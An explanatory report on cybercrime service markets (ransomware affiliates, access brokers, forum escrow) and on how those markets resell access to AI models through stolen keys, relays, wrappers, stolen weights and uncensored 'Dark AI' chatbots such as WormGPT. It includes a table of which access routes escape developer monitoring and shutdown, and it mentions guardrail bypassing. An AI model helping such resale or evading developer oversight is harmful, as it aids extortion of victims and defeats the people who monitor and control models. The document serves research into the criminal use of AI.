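# How criminal service markets absorb and resell access to capable AI agents

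## How cybercrime service markets work

Cybercrime-as-a-service is the sale or rental of a criminal capability, often with support, to people who do not build it themselves. A customer can rent malicious software by the month, buy a working login to a company's network, or pay someone else to send spam. Much of the trade runs through online forums, where strangers advertise under pseudonyms and pay in cryptocurrency. Several of the best-established forums are in Russian. *The Changing Economics of Cybercrime-as-a-Service* (Singh, 2026) reports that underground forums now carry AI tools for scouting targets and finding weaknesses, sold by subscription in several tiers. The sellers of these tools could use business methods already established in the older trade.

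### From building tools to renting them

In the 1980s, a small number of fairly skilled people wrote their own tools and broke into corporate and government networks, often with surprising success. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes how a market then developed, first in tools and later in services. The web brought in many novices who ran other people's tools without much idea of how they worked, and some toolmakers began to sell their tools. Because the tools were hard to use, a second market developed for help with configuring and running them. Over time, selling the tool and the help together as a service became more profitable. As tools became standardised, low-paid staff with almost no technical skill could run parts of the operation, and separate groups could each specialise in one step of a crime.

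Help is a large part of what cybercrime services sell. Collier, Clayton and colleagues point out in *Cybercrime is (often) boring* that criminals no longer need to build a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) because they can rent one from specialists, who spend much of their time on tedious administration and maintenance.

A crypter disguises a malicious program so that antivirus software does not recognise it. The disguise stops working once antivirus companies learn to detect it, which favours renting a crypter over buying one. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (Jeannot, Marion and colleagues, 2026) covers 491 threads about crypters posted between 2020 and 2025 on Exploit, a large Russian-language forum. Sellers there renew the disguise every day or two, and one cheap service does so every four hours. One seller charged $600 a month, or $1,100 for three months, and later offered the complete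 source code for $2,000.

At the monthly rate, the code cost less than four months' rent. But the disguise has stopped working by the second week, so whoever owns the code needs a developer to maintain it, and the forum's recruitment posts offer such developers $5,000 to $15,000 a month. Sellers also have reason to prefer renting, because a renter pays again next month, whereas someone who buys the code may become a competitor. Jeannot and colleagues place these buyers halfway between customer and future seller. Code sales still happen, at $1,500 to $20,000. All of these are advertised prices, and nobody outside the deals knows how many went through or whether the goods worked. Experienced forum members think most crypter sellers are either frauds or not good enough.

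### One ransomware attack, and who does what

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attackers can demand money for the key. Most groups now also copy the data first and threaten to publish it, so they can demand payment even from a victim with good backups. Different people do different parts of the work, and they may never learn each other's names.

ALPHV, also called BlackCat, was a ransomware programme that hit more than 1,000 victims. Its developers wrote and updated the software and kept its websites running, according to the US Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*. They left the attacks to affiliates, partners who use another group's tools and share the proceeds with it. In 2023, three Americans who worked in cybersecurity became affiliates.

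An affiliate who needs a way into a victim's network can buy one from an initial-access broker, who sells working access and leaves the later attack to the buyer. Brokers used to sell mainly passwords, but Singh finds that they increasingly sell live sessions, copied from an employee's browser after the employee has logged in, so changing the password does not lock the intruder out.

Once inside the victim's network, the affiliate steals data and runs the ransomware. The developer usually hosts a control panel, storage for the stolen files, a site on which to publish them, and a chat page for the victim. Some groups now rent out this infrastructure by itself. Sophos' *Ransomware Groups Evolve Affiliate Models* describes how DragonForce lets affiliates use its infrastructure under their own brand and with their own ransomware.

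A good deal is known about the negotiation that follows because an intruder hacked LockBit, for some years the most prolific ransomware programme, and published the database behind its control panel in May 2025. *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) analyses 51 of the chats in it. The affiliates follow a routine in which they introduce themselves, state the demand, decrypt a sample file to prove that they can, haggle, and threaten. They also read the stolen files before naming a price. Several quoted the victim's insurance contract, and one cited the victim's bank balance. Many victims hire a professional negotiator, but negotiators can betray their clients. One of the three Americans in the ALPHV case worked as a negotiator for ransomware victims and passed their confidential information to attackers to push the ransom up.

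The last job is cashing out. Castaño and colleagues followed the money from 19 Bitcoin addresses that LockBit's affiliates had given to victims. About a fifth usually went straight to an address belonging to LockBit. The rest often passed through one or two more transactions into very large pooled addresses belonging to two known cryptocurrency exchanges, where it mixed with other people's money, obscuring the trail.

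### Who gets what

The affiliate takes most of the ransom. The three Americans agreed to pay ALPHV's administrators 20%. One victim paid about $1.2 million, so the administrators received roughly $240,000 and each of the three about $320,000. In 16 of the 19 LockBit cases, the group's own address received between 19% and 20% of the payment, and Castaño and colleagues reasonably infer that the rest went to the affiliate. Court documents and traced payments are about the best evidence available on this trade.

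Other figures come from recruitment advertisements, which are weaker evidence of what anyone receives but do show what a group thinks it must offer. In 2025 a group called Anubis advertised that affiliates would keep 80% if they ran its ransomware, 60% if they only stole data, and 50% if they had already broken in and wanted help extorting the victim. The share falls as Anubis does more of the work. In May 2026 a newer group, The Gentlemen, was offering recruits 90%, according to Flare's *Ransomware-as-a-Service* (2026). These terms are generous for people who did not write the software, most likely because affiliates can leave. *Showing the Receipts* (2024) describes them as moving freely between groups in search of better commission or better ransomware.

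Brokers mostly charge a flat price. The security company Rapid7 found an average asking price of $2,726 on three forums in the second half of 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Exploit Low-Cost Initial Access Broker Market* reported that over a third of the listings were priced between $500 and $1,000. For the second half of 2025, Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026) gives an average of $113,275. Prices almost certainly did not rise fortyfold between the two periods. Rapid7 had added two forums to its sample, and one of them, DarkForums, had far higher asking prices than any other, which raised the average. The average on the other new forum, the invitation-only RAMP, was about $6,400. Prices on Exploit were six times higher than the year before, while those on BreachForums had halved.

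An advertised foothold therefore probably costs a few thousand dollars, though many are cheaper. The most valuable access may never be listed publicly. The security company Group-IB counted 27% fewer public listings in 2025 and attributes the drop to the best credentials moving into private sales. Even so, the gap between what a broker charges and what an affiliate can earn is very wide. When a broker is paid up front, the affiliate alone bears the risk that the victim refuses to pay.

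### Trading without courts

At every handoff in that chain, the seller can take the money and vanish, or the buyer can take the goods and refuse to pay, and neither can sue. The forums have therefore built substitutes for contract law, and the established Russian-language forums have built the most.

Reputation is the simplest way to establish trust. On Exploit, members vote each other up or down, and the forum displays the sum as a score. Buyers openly scold one another for dealing with sellers who have no reputation. Newcomers have to earn one, so one crypter seller offered the first three jobs free, but only to customers with a score of at least 15, because reviews from members with low scores carry little weight. Scores can mislead, though. *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep* (2023) notes that market participants abuse reputation systems, and that forums can respond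 by allowing feedback only after a trade.

Deposits back a seller's reputation with money. When Exploit's moderators doubt a seller, they close the seller's thread and reopen it only after the seller deposits money with the forum. Jeannot and colleagues saw moderators demand between $500 and $1,800.

Escrow is an arrangement in which a third party, often a forum administrator, holds payment until the buyer has what was promised. Russian-language forums call this person the guarantor. Accounts from Security Magazine, ReliaQuest and Sophos' *The scammers who scam scammers on cybercrime forums part 2* agree on the order of events:

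1. The buyer and seller agree terms, fill in the forum's escrow form and contact the guarantor.
2. The buyer sends the money to the guarantor, not to the seller.
3. The seller delivers.
4. The buyer checks the goods and tells the guarantor that they are as advertised.
5. The guarantor pays the seller, usually after taking a commission.

If the buyer says the goods are bad, the guarantor decides who gets the money. Escrow is optional on most forums, but a seller who refuses it looks suspicious and can be banned on some forums.

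Disputes over deals made outside escrow can go to public arbitration. By 2022 members had reported about 2,500 scams on Exploit and about 760 on XSS, another Russian-language forum, according to Sophos' *The scammers who scam scammers on cybercrime forums part 1*. Wixey (2022), in *Scammers Who Scam Scammers, Hackers Who Hack Hackers*, counted 211 open claims on Exploit, totalling just over $1 million. Most were small, with a median of $600, but the largest was for $160,000. The only penalties are loss of a deposit, blacklisting and expulsion.

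The whole arrangement depends on the honesty of whoever holds the money. Some fraudsters impersonate guarantors. Even a real guarantor can disappear. In July 2025, Ukrainian police arrested a man they suspect of running the forum XSS. Europol, the EU's police agency, alleges that he arbitrated disputes, guaranteed transactions and made more than €7 million from the forum and a private messaging service, according to AP's *Ukrainian security services arrest suspected administrator of Russian-language cybercrime platform* (2025). Krebs on Security (2025) found that when XSS reopened under new management, members' balances were zero and the new administrator was asking them for a fresh deposit.

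### The ALPHV dispute

The best-known failure of trust in this market involved ALPHV and an affiliate who called himself Notchy. In February 2024 an attack shut down systems at Change Healthcare, an American company that processes prescriptions and payments for hospitals and pharmacies. Krebs on Security (2024) reported that on 1 March a Bitcoin address researchers had already tied to ALPHV received about $22 million in a single payment. Two days later Notchy complained on RAMP that ALPHV had kept all of it, suspended his account and put him off with excuses. He also said he still had four terabytes of the stolen data. At the time, Change Healthcare would neither confirm nor deny that it had paid.

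ALPHV gave its affiliates between 60% and 90%, so Notchy's share would have been between $13 million and $20 million. On 5 March a representative of the group announced that it was closing, blamed the police and said it had found a buyer for its source code. ALPHV's website now displayed an FBI seizure notice. Fabian Wosar, who led ransomware research at the security firm Emsisoft, examined the page and concluded that the group had copied the notice from a genuine seizure the previous December. He called the closure an exit scam, meaning that the operators had taken everyone's money and left. RAMP's administrator, who was responsible for judging Notchy's claim, reached the same conclusion, according to SOCRadar's *ALPHV's Roller Coaster, $22 Million Ransom*.

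The arbitration reached a verdict, but the forum had no money to award Notchy because the ransom had gone directly to an address ALPHV controlled, with no guarantor in between. The forum could only damage ALPHV's reputation. That is a serious threat to a group that plans to keep trading, but ALPHV had less reason to care. The FBI had infiltrated it in December, it had already raised commissions to as much as 90% to keep affiliates from leaving, and $22 million was probably more than its reputation was still worth. A forum deposit of about a thousand dollars is also too small to deter theft on this scale. Paying the ransom didn't protect Change Healthcare either, whatever it had been promised, because Notchy still held the data and had not been paid.

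This distrust has changed how the trade is organised more than it has reduced its size. Group-IB reports that experienced affiliates now see dependence on a single programme as a liability, and that some have set up on their own. According to Check Point's *The State of Ransomware* (2026), one of these was the founder of The Gentlemen, who left Qilin, then the largest programme, after a dispute over roughly $48,000 in unpaid commission. Within months, his own group ranked third in the world by number of claimed victims. Programmes are also wary of affiliates. When LockBit was rebuilding after police raids, it asked each new affiliate for a deposit of about $500.

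### What there is to sell in AI

Hughes and colleagues observe that the cybercrime underground rarely produces new technology. It lacks the research money and organisation to do so, but it is good at adapting what industry and governments have already built. AI is an extreme case because training a leading model takes enormous amounts of computing power and money. These markets can instead offer some form of access to a model that somebody else made.

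An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, that are learned in training. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. People can usually use it only through its developer or a cloud provider, which keeps the weights on its own machines and answers requests over the internet. Developers add guardrails, which include training, filters and monitoring, to try to stop the model from helping with harmful requests. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, where the developer can't monitor its use.

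The simplest product is a subscription, an ordinary monthly account on the developer's website or app. An API key is a secret code that lets software use a model and charges the use to an account, which suits customers who want to send thousands of requests automatically. Subscriptions and keys are easy to resell and worth stealing. LLMjacking is the use or resale of AI models through stolen credentials or hijacked servers, at the victim's expense. A relay passes customers' requests to a model through a pool of accounts it controls, so customers never hold an account or key themselves. A wrapper puts a new name and interface on someone else's model, and customers may think a criminal built the model.

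An AI agent is a model connected to software that lets it use tools and take many steps towards a goal with little supervision. Hughes and colleagues explain how this works for programming. The developer trains the model to write commands, such as one to read or change a file. A separate program extracts the commands from the model's answer, runs them, and sends the results back with the next request. Repeating this loop lets the agent work through a long task. Because the model and the program are separate, a seller can supply one without owning the other.

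Who can watch or stop each of these depends on where it runs:

| What the buyer gets | Who can see how it is used | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | The developer, and anyone else with the password | The developer, the account's owner, or a reseller who changes the password |
| API key | The developer or cloud provider; the key's owner sees at least the bill | The same parties, by cancelling the key |
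| Relay | The relay's operator; the developer sees requests but not whose they are | The operator, one customer at a time; the developer, one account at a time |
| Wrapper | The seller, plus the developer if the model runs on the developer's servers | The same parties |
| Complete agent | Whoever runs the model, and the seller if the surrounding program runs on the seller's machines | The same parties, though a program on the buyer's own computer can be pointed at another model |
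| Model weights | Only the holder, if the hardware is the holder's own | Nobody; a hosting company can switch off a rented machine but cannot recall the copies |

Developers have difficulty stopping a relay because banning one account does not cut off the customer behind it, whose next request can go through another account in the pool. If the seller has built a wrapper on an open-weight model, no developer can switch it off. Customers may have no easy way to tell which kind of service they have bought.

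Someone who has a model's weights can run it without the filters and monitoring on the developer's servers. The model keeps its trained reluctance to help, but the holder can weaken that with further training. If the developer of a frontier model has not released the weights, a criminal would have to steal them. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a partial substitute for having the weights. It requires only ordinary access and a great many requests, and it produces an imitation that the imitator fully controls.

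Model weights are like a crypter's source code in that whoever has them holds the product itself, not just access to it. But a crypter stops working within days if nobody maintains it, while a copy of a model keeps working even if better ones overtake it. Rentals differ too, because someone who rents out a crypter owns the code and can keep the service going for as long as it pays, whereas a reseller of a frontier model depends on a developer who would close the account on discovering it. If that happens halfway through a month that the customer has already paid for, no forum guarantor can order the developer to reopen the account.

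## What economic theory predicts about selling AI agents to criminals

The terms of sale determine who pays to run the model, who loses money when an attack fails, and who bears the loss when a developer closes a reseller's account. Criminals in other trades already divide such costs between seller and customer in several ways, and each has a counterpart for AI.

### Four ways to package a capable model

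The simplest product is raw access, meaning an account, an API key or a place on a relay. The seller sells only this access and leaves the rest to the customer, much as an initial-access broker sells a way into a network.

The seller of a wrapper also has to pay for the model out of customers' subscriptions and find new access when it loses a source. Selling a crypter is similar, because the seller's main job is keeping the product working while someone else tries to stop it.

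With a managed agent, the customer names a goal and the seller runs both the model and the program around it. The closest existing business is renting out a botnet. A flat fee may not cover the seller's costs, because an agent may send thousands of requests for one goal and the customers who expect to use it most have the most reason to sign up. Sellers would probably have to cap usage. A flat fee is also a poor guarantee of quality, since the seller is paid whether or not the attack works and risks only its reputation.

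A seller who takes a share of the proceeds has a reason to care whether the customer makes money. The seller then resembles a ransomware programme, and the customer an affiliate. This arrangement suits extortion better than quiet fraud, because the seller has to be able to see the proceeds. A ransom goes to a known address, but a customer who uses an agent for fraud can under-report the takings. The seller also has to pay for computing long before any victim pays. Cybercriminals can't raise outside investment, so they have to fund new products from profits. The security blog Light Blue Touchpaper compares them to a tech startup "with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". Few could afford to run a hundred customers' agents for weeks on credit. They could avoid the computing bill by using stolen access, but they can lose that access as soon as its owner notices.

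| Package | Who pays to run the model | Who loses if the attack fails | Who loses if the developer cuts off access | Closest existing role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw access | The customer, or the theft victim if the access is stolen | The customer | The customer, unless the seller promised a replacement | Initial-access broker |
| Wrapper | The seller, from subscriptions | The customer | The seller first, then subscribers if it finds no other model | Crypter seller |
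| Managed agent, flat fee | The seller | The customer | Both, since the seller must restore the service and the customer may lose a half-finished attack | Botnet operator |
| Agent for a share of proceeds | The seller | Both, since the seller loses computing costs and the customer loses time | Mostly the seller | Ransomware programme |

### When an attempt pays

An attempt is worth making if the chance of success, *p*, multiplied by the proceeds, *V*, is greater than the cost of the attempt, *c*. The target therefore has to yield more than *c* ÷ *p*.

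Suppose AI access for one attempt costs $1,000 and one attempt in 20 succeeds. Each success then costs $20,000 on average, so only targets that yield more than that are worth attacking. If access becomes 90% cheaper, an attempt costs $100 and the threshold falls to $2,000. Resellers do advertise deep discounts on frontier models, but the numbers here and the targets below are invented.

| Target | Proceeds if the attack succeeds | Average profit per attempt at $1,000 | Average profit per attempt at $100 |
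|---|---|---|---|
| Corner shop | $1,000 | −$950 | −$50 |
| Dental practice | $5,000 | −$750 | $150 |
| Small manufacturer | $15,000 | −$250 | $650 |
| Large distributor | $100,000 | $4,000 | $4,900 |

Cheaper access makes the dental practice and the manufacturer worth attacking. The distributor was already worth attacking, and the profit from doing so rises by less than a quarter. In this simple case, cheaper access mainly widens the range of victims.

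*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) applies the same reasoning to software flaws. Attackers have tended either to spend heavily on one valuable target, such as a bank, or to look for a single flaw that affects millions of people. They mostly ignore programs with a few hundred users, even badly protected ones, because a flaw in one isn't worth the time a skilled person would need to find it. The paper argues that language models could soon make these programs profitable to attack too.

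The gain shrinks when a successful attack still needs human work. Suppose negotiating with each paying victim and laundering the money costs $6,000 in labor. If one attempt in 20 succeeds, that adds $300 to the average cost of an attempt. The threshold then falls from $26,000 to $8,000, a drop of 69% instead of 90%, and the dental practice is no longer worth attacking.

By contrast, a launderer who charges a percentage raises both thresholds in the same proportion. *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (Herley and Florêncio, 2009) reproduces figures from the security company Symantec in which cash-out services asked for between 8% and 50% of the total. If laundering takes half the proceeds and there are no other human costs, the thresholds double to $40,000 and $4,000, but the fall is still 90%.

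A shortage of people matters more than what they cost. Suppose a crew can handle only five paying victims a month, however many networks its agents break into. Getting five distributors to pay $100,000 each takes 100 attempts on average. Cheaper access raises the crew's monthly profit from $400,000 to $490,000, before paying for its own time, but adds no victims. The crew would also still choose distributors over smaller victims such as dentists.

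The crew might go after harder targets, though. Suppose a well-defended company would pay $150,000, but only one attempt in 100 succeeds. At the old price, the crew spends $100,000 on attempts for each success and keeps $50,000, compared with $80,000 from a distributor. At the new price, it keeps $140,000, compared with $98,000 from the distributor. The discount therefore pushes this crew towards better-defended companies, even though it pushes an attacker with time to spare towards dentists.

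*Ransomware 3.0* (2025) reports that a complete run of its laboratory prototype cost about $0.70 at the prices OpenAI charged for GPT-5, and argues that automation would make smaller victims profitable. But the $0.70 covers only the model, not failed attempts, negotiation or laundering. The low model cost also suggests that discounted access makes little difference to a short attack, since 90% off would save 63 cents. The large saving would come from replacing people with agents. Cheap resold access matters most for agents that use far more computing because they run for a long time or against a great many targets.

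### How criminal businesses grow and stall

The break-even rule covers one attempt. Whether a whole line of crime grows depends on more than that, and Anderson, Clayton and colleagues (2021), in *Silicon den*, approach the question as they would for a startup. Their account has six stages:

1. **Preconditions.** Something makes the business possible. For rented agents, this means models that can finish long tasks, and a supply of accounts or open-weight models to run them on.
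2. **Barriers to entry.** A newcomer needs a skill or resource that is hard to get.
3. **Pathways to scale.** Entrepreneurs compete to find a way of growing beyond a few experiments, such as recruiting affiliates.
4. **Bottlenecks.** Some part of the work is hard to expand, as with the crew that could handle only five victims.
5. **Weak defenders.** The business grows while the people who might stop it are absent or ineffective.
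6. **Saturation.** Competitors use up the victims, machines or customers they all depend on.

Cheap agents lower barriers to entry, but that does little for a business held back by a bottleneck. Hughes and colleagues argue that programming is a fairly marginal skill in cybercrime because so much ready-made code already circulates. They see a harder problem in automating administration, customer management and cashing out while police and companies try to interfere. Collier and colleagues add that maintaining criminal infrastructure is so tedious that people burn out and stop providing their services. An agent that kept servers running and answered customers might therefore help a criminal business more than one that wrote better malware.

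A criminal business built on a frontier model also depends on the model's developer, which tries to prevent criminal use. Using an open-weight model avoids this problem, but these models are usually less capable.

Herley and Florêncio earlier described phishing as a tragedy of the commons, in which anyone can join and each new phisher leaves less for the others. Rented agents could speed up this saturation, because customers with the same agent would tend to find the same easy targets. The break-even example holds the chance of success and the proceeds fixed, but in a crowded market both would fall, and some of the targets that cheap access had made worthwhile would no longer be worth attacking.

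### A crime gang in a box, or business as usual

Hughes and colleagues describe two possible futures, meant to mark the upper and lower limits of how AI might affect this market. They offer both as ways of looking at the evidence, not as forecasts.

The upper-limit scenario is the "Stand-Alone Complex", named after the science-fiction series *Ghost in the Shell*. In this scenario, somebody combines the services that criminals now buy separately into a largely automated "crime gang in a box" and sells it on forums as a source of passive income. People would still be needed because improvised tools break and defenders respond, but more of their work would be low-skilled administration. Automated operations would compete for the same infected machines, hosting and customers, possibly to the point of open conflict. Status might return to the lone hacker, whose skill would now lie in managing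 AI systems.

The lower limit is "vibercrime", a play on "vibe coding", or getting software written by describing it to a chatbot. Criminals adopt AI piecemeal, and their business models stay much as they were. Skilled programmers work somewhat faster, but spend some of the time they save checking the model's code. One programmer can look after more projects and perhaps work for several groups at once. Less skilled people enter the market and fill it with fragile products they don't understand.

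The two scenarios correspond roughly to different packages. Vibercrime requires only raw access, which existing groups fit into their work, while the Stand-Alone Complex requires somebody to sell a managed agent that does most of the job. The line between them is not sharp, because Hughes and colleagues also mention a "drastic reduction" in the staff needed to start and expand a criminal business when they describe vibercrime. If a gang of ten could shrink to two, the market would probably soon change. Hughes and colleagues see elements of both scenarios in their forum data, which run to July 2026, but no major disruption of the technical side of cybercrime.

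The security company Trend Micro expects something nearer the upper limit. In the near term, its researchers Hilt and McArdle expect AI to improve existing attacks, such as phishing. In the medium term, they expect marketplaces to sell criminal agents in several tiers. They also expect cybercrime-as-a-service to give way to what they call "Cybercrime-as-a-Sidekick", in which agents carry out whole sequences of an attack. In the long term, they expect criminal enterprises to run without their creators, and the leaders to become designers and teachers of AI systems. They predict rapid adoption once one leading group shows that a fully integrated system makes money, as happened when cryptocurrency transformed ransomware.

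Much of this is plausible. Hilt and McArdle make the break-even argument themselves, about frauds that require criminals to talk to thousands of people to find a few victims. An agent can hold those conversations at the same time, so frauds that used to cost too much in labour could become profitable. Hilt and McArdle also built prototypes, one of which sorts the data stolen in a ransomware attack and drafts extortion emails to executives. The prototype shows that software can do the task, but not that criminals would earn more by using it. Trend Micro also sells the defences it recommends against such attacks.

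The company's spokesmen also disagree about how quickly cybercrime will be automated. In a press release from Trend Micro (2025), Ryan Flores predicted that people would remember 2026 as the year cybercrime "stopped being a service industry" and became fully automated. McArdle, quoted in ITPro's *Trend Micro issues warning over rise of 'vibe crime'*, expected slow automation and no sudden explosion. Flores was wrong for at least the first part of the year, since The Gentlemen were still recruiting human affiliates in May 2026. McArdle gave no dates, so his prediction is much harder to test.

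### One operator or many specialists

If an agent can find a way into a network, steal the data and draft the ransom demand, one person might do the work now divided between a broker and an affiliate. Agents might instead make each specialist better at one job and create new kinds of specialist. In 1937, the economist Ronald Coase offered a way to think about such choices. He argued that firms exist because using a market has costs, and that when those costs are high, it makes sense to do the work inside one organisation.

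Being cheated is one of the largest costs in criminal markets. Herley and Florêncio studied accounts of the chat channels where criminals traded stolen card numbers in the 2000s. Cheats, known as rippers, took payment and delivered nothing, which worked like a tax on every purchase. In their example, a card number sells for $3.50, and a buyer can make $35 from one that works. If buyers insist on doubling their money, each $3.50 has to bring back $7 on average, so one card in five has to work. At that rate, honest sellers receive $700 from the sale of 1,000 cards and rippers receive $2,800. The 80% rate of cheating follows from assumed figures, since none of the studies they reviewed documented a completed sale.

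Doubt about quality can stop trade altogether. Herley and Florêncio borrow a model that the economist George Akerlof illustrated with used cars. Suppose quality, *q*, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A seller will accept any price above *q*, and a buyer would pay up to 1.5*q* if the quality were visible. Because buyers can't see the quality, they have to go by the average. At a price *p*, only goods worth less than *p* to their sellers come to market, so the average quality is *p*/2 and buyers will pay no more than three quarters of *p*. This is true at every price, so nobody trades, even though buyers would pay enough to satisfy the seller of every item if they could see its quality.

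Herley and Florêncio concluded that serious criminals would form gangs and leave the open market to novices and cheats. That was probably too pessimistic about the market. Distrust makes specialisation harder, but Lusthaus (2025), in *The Cybercrime Industry*, describes a highly specialised industry that grew up despite intense distrust, and calls this a paradox. This may be partly because the forums have escrow, deposits and reputation scores, while the chat channels had little more than lists of known rippers.

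Agents change the cost of doing the work oneself, which is the other side of Coase's comparison. Rapid7's average asking price for network access in late 2024 was $2,726. If half the sellers were cheats, a working foothold would cost twice that on average, or $5,452. An affiliate whose agent could find an equally good way in for $1,000 would stop buying access.

Brokers can use the same agents. If their costs fall as far as the affiliate's, competition should lower the price of a foothold, and a broker who was better at the job before will still be better at it. This favours continued specialisation, but buying a foothold also means finding a seller, paying a guarantor and waiting for delivery, which take about as long for a $300 purchase as for a $3,000 one. As the work gets cheaper, this overhead becomes a larger part of the total cost, and it makes more sense for an operator to do routine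 steps alone.

Specialists also have advantages that don't depend on what agents can do. A broker who never handles a ransom takes less legal risk than one who does. Somebody also has to keep the agents running by replacing closed accounts and switching between models. Much of that cost is the same for one user as for a hundred, so it is cheaper for one supplier to serve many customers. *Plug and Prey?*, a study of online anonymous markets, examines which parts of criminal supply chains become goods that anyone can buy, and access to agents looks like a strong candidate.

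Operators would therefore most likely take over more of the routine steps in an attack, while depending more on specialist suppliers of AI access. Trend Micro's forecast allows for this, because a single orchestrating program controls its specialised agents, so one person could run them all.

An access broker would have to choose between selling its access to a company's network and using that access to extort the company. Suppose the access would sell for $3,000, and an extortion attempt would have a one-in-ten chance of bringing in $50,000, or $5,000 on average. If the labour for the attempt costs $4,000, attacking would make only $1,000 on average, so the broker sells. If an AI agent cuts the labour cost to $400, attacking would make $4,600 on average. A broker who could tolerate getting nothing nine times out of ten would then do better to attack, but one with bills to pay might still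 prefer the certain $3,000. These figures are also illustrative, and they assume that the broker can negotiate a ransom and launder the money, which many presumably can't.

A broker might do some of each, using agents to find more footholds and inspect the networks behind them, then keeping the best and selling the rest. Once buyers realised this, they would pay less, which would give brokers a reason to hold back still more, much as in Akerlof's model. If agents mainly help with breaking in, there should be more listings at lower prices, but if they mainly help with making money afterwards, good listings should become scarce. The fall in public listings that Group-IB counted in 2025 fits the scarcity prediction, but a move to private sales would explain it even if agents played no part.

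### Why rent out an agent that makes money?

Herley and Florêncio asked why anyone would sell a stolen card worth $2,000 for 50 cents. They answered that goods on the open market are mostly easy to acquire and hard to turn into money. The same question applies to an agent that supposedly earns a profit without supervision, since its owner could run more copies of it instead of selling it.

Criminals may sell access to an agent because using it doesn't make money. Herley and Florêncio suggest that people who have tried spamming or phishing without success may find it easier to sell services to others who haven't yet learned how hard it is to profit. They compare this to the Klondike gold rush of the 1890s. More than 100,000 prospectors set out and spent an average of $1,000 each, or over $100 million in total, to extract about $50 million worth of gold. Seattle merchants sold them more than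 $25 million worth of goods.

The spam trade is a more recent cautionary example. Herley and Florêncio cite a study of a campaign that sent 350 million emails and made 28 sales, worth $2,731.88 in total. Some reports put the price of sending spam at $80 per million messages. At that rate the campaign would have cost $28,000, about ten times what it earned, so nobody could have profited by renting the botnet. The study's evidence suggested that the botnet's controllers were sending the spam for themselves.

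Yet ransomware developers have rented out their profitable tools for years. They do it because affiliates supply what the developers lack, above all the labour of breaking in and negotiating, and take on much of the risk of arrest. An agent's owner might have similar reasons. An owner who can handle only five victims a month can earn more by also renting the agent to other crews. Renting also turns an uncertain income into a steady one. And unlike a stolen card number, an agent is not used up when somebody else uses it, although other crews may use up the supply of easy victims.

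These reasons weaken as the agent becomes more capable. A ransomware developer needs affiliates because the software doesn't do the whole job. If an agent could do the whole job, customers would have little to contribute apart from money and a willingness to take the blame, and the owner would have less reason to share the profits. The most complete version of the Stand-Alone Complex, sold as passive income to anyone who can pay, is therefore the least believable. A more believable product would still need something from the customer, such as a foothold in a network, a language the seller doesn't speak, or a way to launder the money.

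The form of payment also gives a buyer some evidence of whether the agent works. A seller who pays for the computing and takes only a share of the proceeds loses money if the agent fails, while a seller who charges a flat fee in advance profits even if it fails. But a flat fee doesn't prove the agent is worthless, because a seller who can't see what customers earn has no reliable way to collect a share.

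## What forum data show about demand and supply

If the economic reasoning is right, criminal forums should carry many offers of access to AI models and very few agents that earn money unaided. Researchers can check this against forum posts, where members advertise, complain and ask each other for help. Hughes and colleagues have made the fullest attempt so far, testing their two scenarios against several years of posts.

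### The Cambridge archive

The data come from CrimeBB, an archive at the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre that holds more than 100 million posts from forums and chat channels and goes back more than 15 years. Some forums cover hacking in general, while others specialise in hijacked accounts, romance scams, video-game cheating or schemes for passive income.

The researchers searched for words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model". They included a whole thread if anything in it matched, and every thread on a board (a section of a forum) if the board's name matched. After dropping everything older than November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, they had 97,895 threads up to 10 December 2025. This is the size of the pool they searched for discussion of AI. People often call these threads AI-related, but a thread about a new phone model would also qualify.

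The researchers sorted the threads with a topic model, which groups texts with similar meanings. It produced 122 topics, 11 of which they judged to be about AI. They never found more than 100 threads in a month within those topics. But the model left many threads ungrouped, including 43.7% of those on six boards devoted to AI, so its output is better for following trends than for measuring the amount of discussion.

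Two researchers then read 3,203 threads. They drew 300 at random across forums and dates, and another 300 at random across topics. A small open-weight language model selected the other 2,603 as being about coding or hacking with AI. About 80% of its selections were relevant, but they would have been badly misleading on their own. Most were long programming discussions, and the random samples showed that other uses of AI were far more common.

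The researchers later extended the pool to 10 July 2026, bringing it to 175,290 threads. They read 575 threads for this update, and the language model had picked 548 of them, so their findings about 2026 rest on a smaller and more skewed sample than their earlier findings.

### The rise and decline of WormGPT

Hughes and colleagues use the name "Dark AI" for chatbots sold to criminals as having no guardrails. The best known is WormGPT. SOCRadar's *WormGPT* (2026) dates the chatbot's first advert to 28 June 2023. The chatbot ran on GPT-J, an open-weight model, and cost from €60 a month to €5,000 for a private installation, according to Enterprise Security Tech. It closed that August, after the journalist Brian Krebs named its developer.

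The name has lasted much longer than the product. In *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, a Trend Micro report on the market at the end of 2025, Ciancaglini and Sancho found many Telegram channels and chatbots using the name. The later versions share no code with the original and are often wrappers on commercial models, according to Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026). CSO Online (2026) reported that some operators take the money and provide nothing.

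In the Cambridge archive, most posts about Dark AI were requests for free access or speculation about how it might affect hacking. Members who had tried these tools tended to report that the tools couldn't produce working code without a lot of expert guidance. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence of beginners succeeding with them. The makers of one such product, also built on GPT-J, eventually told a forum that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and that anybody could get similar results from the underlying model.

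Forum discussion of Dark AI declined from early 2024, as members turned to ways of bypassing the guardrails of mainstream models. WormGPT came up in fewer than 25 threads at any one time. Ciancaglini and Sancho also found that the weekly appearance of new brands had ended, and they found no home-grown models running on criminals' own machines.

Discussion can also decline while use continues. Threads about generating articles with AI peaked early and then declined, and Hughes and colleagues think this may be because the method worked and people no longer needed to discuss it. Only reading the posts can show whether use fell too. The people generating articles had shared strategies and reported successes, while the people discussing Dark AI had mostly asked for a free login.

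### Many accounts, hardly any agents

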